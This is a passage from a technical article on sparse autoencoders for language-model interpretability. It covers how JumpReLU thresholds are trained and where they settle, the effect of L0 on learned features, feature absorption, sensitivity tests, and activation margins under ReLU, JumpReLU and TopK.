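Here $f_i$ is the feature's value, $n_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not, and the symbol $\eth$ marks a substitute for a true derivative. Outside this window both slopes are zero. In effect, the gradient calculation replaces a jump of height $\theta$ with a steep ramp of width $\varepsilon$. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the resulting gradient is

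$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha\,\in\,W}\big(I_i(\mathbf{x}_\alpha)-\lambda\big),$$

where $W$ is the set of inputs whose pre-activations fall in the window. This is a kernel density estimate, a standard statistical method for estimating a density from a sample, applied to the exact gradient above. The invented slopes therefore have a justification beyond the fact that they work.

The window width $\varepsilon$ trades noise against bias. In the example, an input just above the threshold of 0.30 has no reconstruction error, so it contributes $0-0.04=-0.04$. An input just below contributes $0.18-0.04=0.14$. The estimate reaches the correct value, 0.05, only by averaging inputs from both sides. With a batch of 4,096 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the values used in *Jumping Ahead*, about four inputs would fall in the window, so a single batch gives a very rough estimate. A window of 0.1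 would include about 400, but some of them would lie 0.05 away from the threshold, where the gain is different. The window's shape matters much less than its width, since triangular and Gaussian versions gave similar results.

In this scheme the sparsity penalty acts only on the thresholds. The encoder and decoder receive gradients from the reconstruction error alone, as they do in TopK.

The estimator is still in general use. He and colleagues adopted it for their Qwen3 autoencoders, and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses it to train thresholds. That paper reports that training was highly sensitive to the numerical scale of the activations, and that stable training across layers required dividing each layer's activations by their standard deviation. Some sensitivity is expected, because a fixed $\varepsilon$ covers a smaller share of the pre-activations when they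 are larger.

### Where the threshold comes to rest

The threshold stops moving when its gradient is zero. This usually means that the bracket is zero, so a feature exactly at its threshold reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average. If the reduction is larger, the threshold falls and the feature becomes active on more inputs. If it is smaller, the threshold rises. The gradient is also zero wherever the density is zero, so a threshold that reaches such a region stays there.

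The simplest case is an isolated feature, one whose decoder direction has length one and doesn't overlap with any other active feature. Keeping a coefficient of size $a$ reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and costs $\lambda$, so it pays to keep the coefficient only if $a$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The best threshold is therefore

$$\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.04$, the threshold settles at 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 falls to 0.2 because the gain at 0.3 is 0.09, which is more than $\lambda$. A threshold of 0.1 rises to 0.2 because the gain at 0.1 is only 0.01. Quadrupling $\lambda$ doubles the value at which the threshold settles.

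Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the same cut-off by treating the encoder as a single step of the proximal gradient method, a standard iterative procedure for finding sparse codes. If the penalty counts active features, that step is JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. They halve the squared error in their loss, so their $\lambda$ is half the one used here and the two thresholds agree. An L1 penalty instead gives a shifted ReLU, and a hard limit on the number of active features gives TopK. A single step solves the sparse coding problem exactly only when the decoder directions are perpendicular.

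The $\sqrt{\lambda}$ calculation does not depend on what the feature represents. Isolated features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for commas would get the same threshold. The threshold is the strength at which including a feature reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the sparsity penalty. Training has no labels for where a concept begins to be present, so it never compares the threshold with that point.

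Interference from other concepts raises the threshold. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the inputs with a pre-activation of $\theta$ contain the feature's direction at that strength. On the rest, the pre-activation comes entirely from other concepts, which other active features already reconstruct. Including the feature improves the reconstruction on the first group and worsens it on the others, so the average gain is $(2q-1)\theta^2$. If $q$ is three-quarters, the gain is half of what it would be without interference, and the threshold settles at $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, or 0.28 instead of 0.2. If $q$ is a half or less, there is no gain, and the threshold rises until it reaches pre-activations at which the feature's direction is more often present. Training therefore accounts for false positives only to the extent that they harm the reconstruction.

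Some autoencoders are trained without a fixed penalty per active feature. *Jumping Ahead* also gives a loss that targets a chosen number of active features $T$, with the sparsity term $\lambda\,(L_0/T-1)^2$. One more active feature changes this term by roughly $2\lambda\,(L_0/T-1)/T$, which is positive when L0 is above the target and negative when it is below. The penalty per feature therefore adjusts during training until L0 is close to $T$. McDougall and colleagues used a penalty of this kind for Gemma Scope 2, so the thresholds in that suite reflect the L0 they chose.

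### Anthropic's training method

In January 2025, Anthropic published a different way to train JumpReLU autoencoders. It keeps the straight-through estimator but changes much of what surrounds it.

The sparsity penalty now trains every parameter, so training can increase sparsity by lowering weak scores through the encoder as well as by raising thresholds. The tanh penalty, $\lambda_S\tanh(4 f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|)$ for each feature, reaches 96% of its maximum when the feature contributes a vector of length 0.5.

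The window is also much wider. Anthropic rescales the activations so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates, and sets $\varepsilon$ to 2. With 2,500 coordinates the average length is 50, so the window is 4% of a typical activation's length, compared with about 0.1% in *Jumping Ahead*. By the reasoning above, the wider window should give a steadier but more biased gradient.

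Two further changes affect how L0 develops. Anthropic sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 features are initially active on each input, and raises the sparsity weight linearly from zero over the whole run. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raised theirs over only the first 10,000 steps. The last change is a penalty on inactive features, proportional to how far each falls short of its threshold, which greatly reduces the number of dead features (those that have stopped activating). Its weight has to be tiny, about three millionths, because almost every feature is inactive on almost every input.

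Anthropic offered the method as a starting point for others and had not tested each choice extensively. The evidence that it makes training easier is informal. One researcher who tried both methods found that, with the original, changing the sparsity weight hardly affected L0 until about a billion tokens into training, and that the original never worked in toy models. With Anthropic's changes, L0 responded much as it does in a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and training took far fewer tokens. The comparison wasn't controlled and doesn't show which of the changes helped.

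*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) reports similar trouble training thresholds with a straight-through estimator. Its thresholds are part of an adapter, a small added network that steers a language model through sparse features. They could be trained effectively only at a learning rate about 1,000 times higher than the other weights could tolerate, and only in full 32-bit precision. With limited tuning, the thresholded version still did no better than one with an L1 penalty.

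### Does the threshold find the concept anyway?

A threshold set by the sparsity penalty could still settle at the activation level where a concept begins, if the data allowed no other position. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe a case where this seems to happen. They generated artificial activations from 50 known concepts with perpendicular directions, about 11 of them present on an average input, and trained JumpReLU autoencoders by Anthropic's method with a range of sparsity weights. L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of weights, although it should have changed steadily with the weight if the penalty alone determined it.

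This fits the gradient formula, because the density of pre-activations at the threshold can be zero. When concept directions are perpendicular, a feature that has learned the right direction has a pre-activation near zero when its concept is absent and well above zero when it is present. Any threshold in that gap gives the same active set, so a moderate change in the sparsity penalty has no effect. How often such a gap exists in real language models is a separate question. Interference and concepts that vary in strength from faint to strong tend to fill it.

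The same paper's results on Gemma 2 2B are harder to reconcile with a threshold set simply by the sparsity penalty. A lower penalty gives a higher L0 and ought to give lower thresholds, but the learned JumpReLU thresholds rose with L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the thresholds were partly offsetting the encoder biases, which also rose. If a feature's bias and threshold both increase by 0.1, it is active on exactly the same inputs. Anthropic's method also lets decoder directions have any length, which changes how much a feature at a given threshold improves the reconstruction. So $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is a poor guide to the threshold stored in a trained autoencoder, even if the principle behind it holds. A direct test would measure how much features at their thresholds improve the reconstruction, and compare that with the penalty.

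*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests each feature as a detector for a concept. It uses a larger artificial dataset, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, so that the concepts interfere with each other. Across several designs, including JumpReLU, a higher L0 made features miss their concepts less often but raise more false alarms. No L0 avoided both kinds of error, as expected if the sparsity setting determines where a feature lies on this trade-off. On F1, a score that combines the two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, the best design reached about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974. The thresholds can't account for all of this gap, because the autoencoders had only 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, and many features may have learned directions that blend several concepts.

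Detection can also require a much stricter cut-off than reconstruction. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) scores how strongly each token expresses a concept and detects the concept if any token's score exceeds a cut-off. Across image and text datasets, detection generally worked best when the cut-off admitted only the top 5–10% of the scores found where the concept was present. These cut-offs were not learned JumpReLU thresholds, and taking the maximum over many tokens favours a strict cut-off because each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Still, a cut-off chosen for detection need not match one chosen to balance squared error against the number of active features.

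### The wrong L0 gives the wrong features

The sparsity penalty moves the threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that it can also change the directions the autoencoder learns for its features, and therefore what their pre-activations measure.

A feature can make up for a missing neighbour by pointing partly in the neighbour's direction. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1 when present. The first occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The autoencoder may use only one feature at a time. If that feature points exactly along the first concept, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the second concept entirely in the second group, for an average squared error of 0.4. If it points between the two, with weights of 0.6 on the first concept and 0.4 on the second, the error falls to 0.154,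 so training favours this direction even though it matches neither concept.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing in trained autoencoders. In a toy model with five concepts, two of them present on average, they started an autoencoder at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Four of the features absorbed part of the fifth concept, with a positive sign if the fifth concept tended to occur alongside the feature's own concept and a negative sign if it tended not to. In the 50-concept model, a trained autoencoder limited to 5 active features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true directions under the same limit. Researchers usually rank activation functions by comparing reconstruction at equal L0, which would rank the wrong dictionary above the correct one here.

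Too high an L0 also mixes concepts together, but it left many features correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every feature. Autoencoders that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to the correct 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and went up never fully recovered. Anthropic's schedule starts with thousands of active features and gradually raises the sparsity penalty, so it approaches the correct L0 from above, which is the safer direction.

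Nobody knows the correct L0 for real language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. One is the average overlap between decoder directions, which rises when many features contain a piece of the same concept. Another is how well a small set of features can predict labels in more than 100 classification tasks. Both signs suggested an L0 of around 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100. The Gemma Scope 2 targets of at most 150 are also below the suggested range, although they apply to different models.

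This estimate is less certain than the toy results. At some layers, the overlap measure barely changes over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust it more for ruling out L0 values that are much too low than for finding the best one. The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. It dropped from 11 to 7.6 when the dictionary had only 25 features for the 50 toy concepts.

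A single L0 may not suit all the features in one dictionary. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK features in Gemma 2 2B appeared to become cleaner while others appeared to become more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is why JumpReLU, which can give each feature its own threshold, did better than BatchTopK at high L0 in the classification tasks.

If a feature's direction blends several concepts, a better threshold can't correct the direction. The feature will switch on partly because of neighbouring concepts, and steering with it will add some of those concepts and subtract others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this may help explain disappointing results from steering with autoencoder features, though they did not test this.

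### Training with noise

A learned threshold also depends on the distribution of pre-activations during training. Baker and Li (2025) deliberately disturbed that distribution in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder in a variational autoencoder produces an average and a spread for each feature, and training draws a random value from that range. Baker and Li hoped this randomness would lead to more general features. They added it before the activation function, so it could change which features were active as well as their values.

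Their JumpReLU models had 2,048 features and used the target loss described above, with a target L0 of 256. Without noise, L0 settled at about 270. An overshoot of this kind is what one would expect, because the loss makes an extra feature costly only when L0 is above the target. With noise, control of L0 broke down:

| Initial noise (standard deviation) | L0 reached | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
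| none | 270 | 92% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 71% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 63% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 47% |
| 0.61 | 122 | 34% |

At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 203 and 122. When L0 is below the target, the loss rewards extra active features, so the thresholds should have fallen until L0 recovered. Baker and Li explain that the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the loss could lower them. They don't explain the overshoot to 331 at a noise level of 0.22. All the autoencoders were trained on a one-layer language model, with an eighth of the dictionary active at a time, so the numbers may not carry over to larger and sparser autoencoders.

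TopK always activates the target number of features, but noise changed which features it selected more than it did for JumpReLU. Baker and Li ran the same token through a trained model twice and divided the number of features active both times by the number active at least once. For TopK, this overlap was between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the noise, where chance would give 0.07. For JumpReLU, it was about 0.7 at the lower noise levels and 0.26 at the highest. The difference is partly due to how close in value TopK's candidate features are. In a TopK model trained without noise, the last feature selected was typically only 0.0001 higher than the first one rejected, and the smallest noise in the experiment was about 500 times that.

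## Whether an active feature means that the concept is present

Although training never checks a threshold against the point at which a concept begins to be present, people still read a feature's activity as information about concepts. When a feature with the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is active, it is easy to run three claims together:

- The feature is active. Its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, which anyone with the autoencoder can check by arithmetic.
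- The concept is present. The text mentions or describes the bridge, which a reader can judge without looking inside the model.
- The model is using the concept. Information about the bridge affects the model's output, which takes an intervention to test.

Any of these can be true without the others. A model asked to name the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo may use the concept of Norway, which the question never mentions. A passing mention of the bridge can also activate the feature without changing what the model writes next.

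### From a label to a concept

When a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active, people usually infer that the text involves the bridge. This assumes that the label correctly describes the examples it came from, and that those examples are typical of everything that activates the feature, including text that activates it only weakly or that comes from a different kind of source.

People also often conclude from an inactive feature that the concept is absent. This inference is reliable only if the feature is active on nearly every text that contains the concept. A label gives no evidence that it is, because whoever wrote the label saw only texts that activated the feature.

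A feature can be active when its concept is absent, because interference can push the pre-activation just above the threshold. It can also be inactive when the concept is present but faint, because the pre-activation can fall just below the threshold. Since most concepts are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make an active feature unreliable evidence of its concept. Suppose a concept occurs on 100 of 100,000 tokens and its feature is active on 90 of them. If the feature is also active on 0.1% of the other tokens, there are about 100 false alarms, so fewer than half of the tokens that activate the feature contain the concept. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 10 and keep 70 of the true cases. The concept would then be present on seven out of eight tokens that activate the feature, but the feature would miss 30 cases instead of 10.

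If interference is usually weak, most false alarms have pre-activations only slightly above the threshold. A pre-activation five times the threshold is then much better evidence that the concept is present than knowing only that the feature is active.

### How much weak activations mean

The case for a threshold is that it discards weak scores that are hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how easy it is to interpret activations of different strengths. A judge sees five short excerpts, four of which activate a feature at a similar strength, and has to find the one that doesn't activate it. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People succeeded 65% of the time on average over 56 features, and 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest activations.

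When language models judged, accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of a feature's activations than for the weakest. Accuracy was still well above chance for the weakest tenth, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable features. A stricter threshold would therefore discard some information along with the noise.

In a second version of the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. With four of the strongest excerpts and one of the weakest, the judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, found the odd one out 51% of the time. If features only marked a concept as present or absent, the judge would have had to guess. The weakest excerpts therefore often differ visibly in content from the strongest, and a label based on the strongest may not cover them.

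These were TopK autoencoders with $k=32$, trained on a very small language model. TopK had already removed everything below its cut-off, so the results concern weak activations that survived and are not direct evidence about the scores that a cut-off discards.

### Ratings of different designs

Human ratings can test whether hard cut-offs make features easier to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people each rate one feature from every one of 81 autoencoders, which covered three designs (JumpReLU, Gated and TopK), three layers, three sites within each layer, and L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. The raters judged the features in random order, without knowing the design. They saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature mostly had a single meaning.

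The answers were similar for all three designs. With 135 ratings per design, each percentage is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also couldn't show whether a hard cut-off helps, since all three designs have one.

An automated test covered 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders. Google's Gemini Flash read excerpts marked with each feature's activation strengths, wrote an explanation, and then used the explanation to predict the strength at every token. The predictions correlated slightly better with the true strengths for JumpReLU than for Gated, but scores varied far more among features of the same design than between designs. A JumpReLU autoencoder with random, untrained weights scored much worse, though still clearly above zero. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same excerpts it had used to write the explanation,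 so a high score doesn't show that the explanation holds for new text.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders with different activation functions, including ReLU. The test uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space", in either the same sense or two different ones. A good autoencoder's most active feature on the word should be the same in both sentences when the sense is the same, and different when it isn't. On GPT-2 small, ReLU had the best F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK.

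This is weak evidence against thresholds. A threshold determines whether weakly scored features are active, but the test uses only the strongest feature, so the ranking probably reflects differences in the directions that the autoencoders learned. The TopK autoencoders also kept between 96 and 384 features per token, generally more than the 32 to 100 common elsewhere. Minegishi and colleagues warn that the strongest feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

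### Features that are active very often

Average ratings give every feature the same weight, however often it is active. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that equal weighting can be misleading because it doesn't penalise an autoencoder for features that are active often and hard to interpret.

JumpReLU features that are active on more than 10% of tokens make up at most 0.06% of the dictionary. At that level, a random sample of 135 features would have less than a 10% chance of including even one, so the human ratings provide almost no information about them. Yet about eight of them would be active on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did find these features easier to interpret in sparser autoencoders.

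Frequently active features appear to reflect something that is really in the model's activations, rather than an accident of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the frequently active features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no frequently active features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect.

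Some features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. To study these, Sun and colleagues ignored the threshold and measured how far the residual stream points along the feature's decoder direction, because they suspected that the direction encodes the token's position whether or not the score clears the threshold. When a feature tracks a continuous quantity like this, the threshold is a point on the scale and does not mark where the concept begins.

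Some features respond to different things in different texts. One pair of features with opposite directions separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such pairs often moved the model's continuation towards the topic the feature had marked in that passage. For the pairs that responded best to steering, a language model judged how well the continuations matched each feature's examples. It called 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53–80% when they came from other passages. The model seems to use these features, but a reader could not rely on a fixed label to know which concept is present when one of them is active.

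### When similar text leaves a feature inactive

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) measured how reliably features activate on texts similar to ones that already activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini was not given a label for the feature, so a bad label can't explain a low score.

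The main test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million JumpReLU features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. A feature can therefore look clear from its examples and still be inactive on most similar text.

Low scores could just mean that the new texts were poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 new texts that had not activated their features with real activating texts and texts written for other features. Raters who did not know which was which judged 79% of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated.

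Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million. For a given size, it was higher in autoencoders with a higher L0. This would be expected if strict thresholds caused the misses, because a weaker sparsity penalty usually lets more weak scores through. But in a further comparison of seven designs, ReLU autoencoders, whose cut-off is zero, had some of the lowest sensitivity. Though noisy, that comparison suggests that the height of the cut-off is not the only cause.

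The study covers only features that were common enough to provide 15 examples and that usually stayed active when Tian and colleagues shortened the surrounding text. These requirements excluded 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries. The study also didn't record how far pre-activations fell below the threshold. It counts a pre-activation at 99% of the threshold and one far below zero as the same failure, although a slightly lower threshold would fix only the first. Paraphrase tests that group features by margin can distinguish these cases.

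Some misses come from a label that is too broad. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that is most active on the English words "living room" and inactive on their French translation. Karne (2026) studied such failures in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using 300 sentences and the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B. Each feature tested had a content label, such as "political leaders", and was active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The features were inactive on Serbian versions of the same sentence 21% of the time at layer 16 and 30% at layer 53, compared with 15% and 7% for English paraphrases.

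Serbian has two alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing a word. At layer 53, the features missed 26% of cases in the Latin alphabet and 35% in Cyrillic. The label does not indicate this. A narrower label, such as "political leaders, mainly in English", would make the inference safer without changing the threshold. Karne also notes that a more general feature may have been active in place of the missing one, in which case the autoencoder would still have represented some of the content.

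### Feature absorption

Sometimes a more specific feature is active in place of a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The information about the first letter is still present, because the model can spell the word and a simple linear classifier can read its first letter from the activation.

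The decoder direction of the "short" feature overlaps only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the general feature's does. But its activation on "short" is about five times the general feature's typical activation, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. Ablation no longer had a significant effect when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction beforehand. So on "short" the concept is present and the model uses it, even though the feature that seems to represent it is inactive.

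Sparsity explains why an autoencoder learns this. Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so if each concept has its own feature, both features are active. If the penalty counts active features, it is $2\lambda$ for these two. One feature that combines the two directions reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of $\lambda$. An L1 penalty is also smaller for the combined feature. If the two directions are perpendicular and each concept has strength 1, the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ for separate features and $\sqrt{2}\lambda$ for the combined one.

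Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular concepts and an L1 penalty. The autoencoder learned one feature for each concept when the concepts occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the general concept's feature was inactive whenever the specific concept was present.

Lowering the threshold may not make the general feature active on "short" again, because its encoder direction has also changed. In the simplest case, this direction is "starts with S" minus "short". The pre-activation is then 1 for "sun", 1 − 1 = 0 for "short", and 0 for "dog", so no threshold can make the feature active on "short" but not on "dog".

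If the encoder subtracted only half of the "short" direction, the general feature's pre-activation on "short" would be 0.5, and a threshold of 0.4 would make the feature active. But the "short" feature already supplies the whole "starts with S" component, so the general feature would add another 0.5 in the same direction. This would increase the squared error by 0.25 and add a penalty of $\lambda$. Training would therefore favour a higher threshold on these inputs.

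Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and TopK ones, so it is not specific to hard cut-offs. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, the same conditions in which Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity. The true rate is probably higher than Chanin and colleagues measured, because they counted a case only if the general feature was completely inactive and a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer.

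At a higher L0, the first-letter features missed fewer words but gave more false positives, the same trade-off as with the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*. They did worse than the linear classifier at every L0.

### A stricter test of activity

The results of all such tests depend on how strongly a feature must respond to count as active. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues varied this criterion in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction inside another model, Qwen3.6-27B. The trained model received the encoder direction of each of 1,998 features from a BatchTopK autoencoder and wrote eight texts per feature. A feature counted as expressed if at least one text activated it above the autoencoder's threshold, and 11.6% of features were not expressed.

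They then repeated the count with other criteria, several of which compare the feature's activation on the texts with its peak, the strongest activation in a large body of real text. They also used the AUC to measure how well a feature's rarity predicted failure. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing feature is rarer than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 means rarity predicts failure no better than chance.

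| What at least one of the eight texts must do | Features that fail | AUC for rarity |
|---|---|---|
| exceed the threshold | 11.6% | 0.846 |
| reach 10% of the peak | 12.4% | 0.855 |
| reach 50% of the peak | 24.6% | 0.768 |
| reach the peak | 71.6% | 0.579 |
| beat the texts written for other features | 8.7% | 0.555 |

The first two criteria give similar results partly because the threshold is low compared with the peak. Among the features that failed at the threshold, the median peak was 8.6 times the threshold. Those features were active a median of 2,760 times in 60.8 million tokens of real text, so text that activates them exists. Another language model, which was given 16 real excerpts instead of the encoder direction, expressed 95% of a smaller sample of features, compared with 89% for the model trained for the task. Most of the original failures therefore seem to occur because the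 encoder direction leaves out information about a feature's context, not because the threshold is too high to reach.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues conclude that a stricter criterion raises the failure rate without changing which features fail. This holds for thresholds up to half of the peak activation, where rare features remain much more likely to fail. When a text has to reach the peak, rarity predicts failure only slightly better than chance, and about 1,430 features fail instead of about 230. Some 1,200 features fail this strictest test even though at least one of the eight texts activated them.

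## Margin: how small a shift switches a feature

A small change in the input can switch off a feature whose pre-activation is just above its threshold, but not one whose pre-activation is many times higher. The margin measures this difference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define it as a feature's pre-activation minus the cut-off $c_i$ that it has to exceed:

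$$m_i(\mathbf{x}) = \pi_i(\mathbf{x}) - c_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

An active feature has a positive margin, and an inactive one has a margin of zero or less. For ReLU the cut-off is zero. For JumpReLU it is the feature's threshold, so

$$m_i = \pi_i - \theta_i.$$

For TopK it is the $k$th largest pre-activation among all the other features, written $\pi_{-i,(k)}$, because a feature makes the top $k$ only if fewer than $k$ others score higher:

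$$m_i = \pi_i - \pi_{-i,(k)}.$$

Many TopK autoencoders also apply ReLU, which sets any negative score in the top $k$ to zero. If fewer than $k$ features have positive scores, the effective cut-off is zero. Huang and colleagues found that this often happens when $k$ is large.

Now suppose that a feature's pre-activation changes by $\delta$ while its cut-off stays put. The new margin is $m_i + \delta$, which gives an exact condition for a flip:

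- An active feature switches off when $\delta \le -m_i$.
- An inactive feature switches on when $\delta > -m_i$.

To switch a feature, the pre-activation has to move towards the cut-off by at least the margin. Under TopK the cut-off can also move, so $\delta$ has to be the change in the feature's pre-activation minus the change in its cut-off.

### Lowering one score by 0.10

In the earlier four-feature example, with JumpReLU thresholds of 1.0 and $k = 2$, the margins are:

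| Feature | Pre-activation | JumpReLU margin | TopK margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| D | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.85 |

Lowering B's pre-activation by 0.10, to 0.95, has very different effects under the three rules. The last column shows how far the reconstruction moves if the four decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one.

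| Rule | A | B | C | D | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.10 | 1.05 → 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| JumpReLU | 2.10 | 1.05 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| TopK | 2.10 | 1.05 → 0 | 0 → 0.98 | 0 | 1.44 |

Under ReLU, the output changes by exactly as much as the pre-activation did. Under JumpReLU, the same shift changes the output by more than ten times as much. TopK also switches C on, although C's pre-activation stayed the same. C switches on only if its pre-activation exceeds the second-highest among the other features, which dropped from 1.05 to 0.95 when B's pre-activation fell.

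As long as at least $k$ features have positive scores, every feature that enters a TopK active set pushes another one out. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that this rules out a simple kind of composition, in which "yellow shovel" would activate the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow" without dropping any.

One advantage of TopK is that shifting all the pre-activations equally does not change which features it selects. If all four fall by 0.10, their order stays the same and TopK still selects A and B, whereas JumpReLU loses B because B's pre-activation drops below the fixed threshold.

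A small shift can also switch a ReLU feature on or off, but the feature's value barely changes, so the switch has little effect on the reconstruction. It still affects an analysis that records only which features are active, because a value of 0.01 then counts as much as a value of 5.

The size of a negative margin also shows the kind of inactivity. When adjectives switch off some of a noun's features, Bolik and colleagues separate the lost features with pre-activations near zero from those with strongly negative pre-activations. They interpret the first group as weak matches with the activation and the second as suppressed. C's score of 0.98 is a third case, a fairly strong match that falls just short of the threshold. A list of active features would not distinguish C from D.

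### Distance in activation space

The margin is a difference between scores. To find out how far the activation itself has to move, one also needs the length of the encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$. The activations at which a JumpReLU feature's pre-activation equals its threshold form a flat surface perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}_i$, and the distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to that surface is

$$\frac{|m_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|}.$$

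In the two-dimensional example at the start, feature 2 had a pre-activation of 0.2, a threshold of 0.3 and an encoder direction of length one, so the activation was 0.1 away from switching it on. If the encoder direction had been twice as long and the margin the same, the distance would have been 0.05. Raw margins are therefore comparable between features only if their encoder directions have similar lengths.

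This distance is the length of the shortest shift that flips the feature, which is along the encoder direction. A shift $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ in another direction changes the pre-activation by $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta}$, which can be much smaller. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a shift in a random direction would typically have to be about 48 times as long as the shortest one to flip a given feature.

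A dictionary contains thousands of encoder directions, so a shift can align with some of them much more closely than is typical. If 16,384 of them pointed in random directions, the one best aligned with a given shift would have a cosine of about 0.08, roughly four times the typical value. Changes of wording and deliberate interventions also don't shift the activation in random directions. Steering, for instance, often moves it along a feature's own decoder direction.

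Under TopK, the distance depends on two encoder directions. The shortest shift that makes C overtake B has length

$$\frac{\pi_B - \pi_C}{\|\mathbf{w}_B - \mathbf{w}_C\|}.$$

If the two directions are perpendicular and have length one, this is 0.07 divided by 1.41, or 0.05. If their cosine is 0.9 instead, it is 0.16. Similar features are harder to reorder because most shifts raise or lower both scores together.

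### The chance of a wrong call

Suppose someone predicts a feature's pre-activation, perhaps after an intervention, with an error of $\varepsilon$. The prediction will be wrong about whether the feature is active if the threshold lies between the predicted and true values.

If the true margin is known, the chance of this follows from the distribution of the error. Huang and colleagues give the formula for shifts caused by paraphrasing, and it works equally well for prediction errors. If the error is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of wrongly calling an active feature inactive is

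$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-m_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

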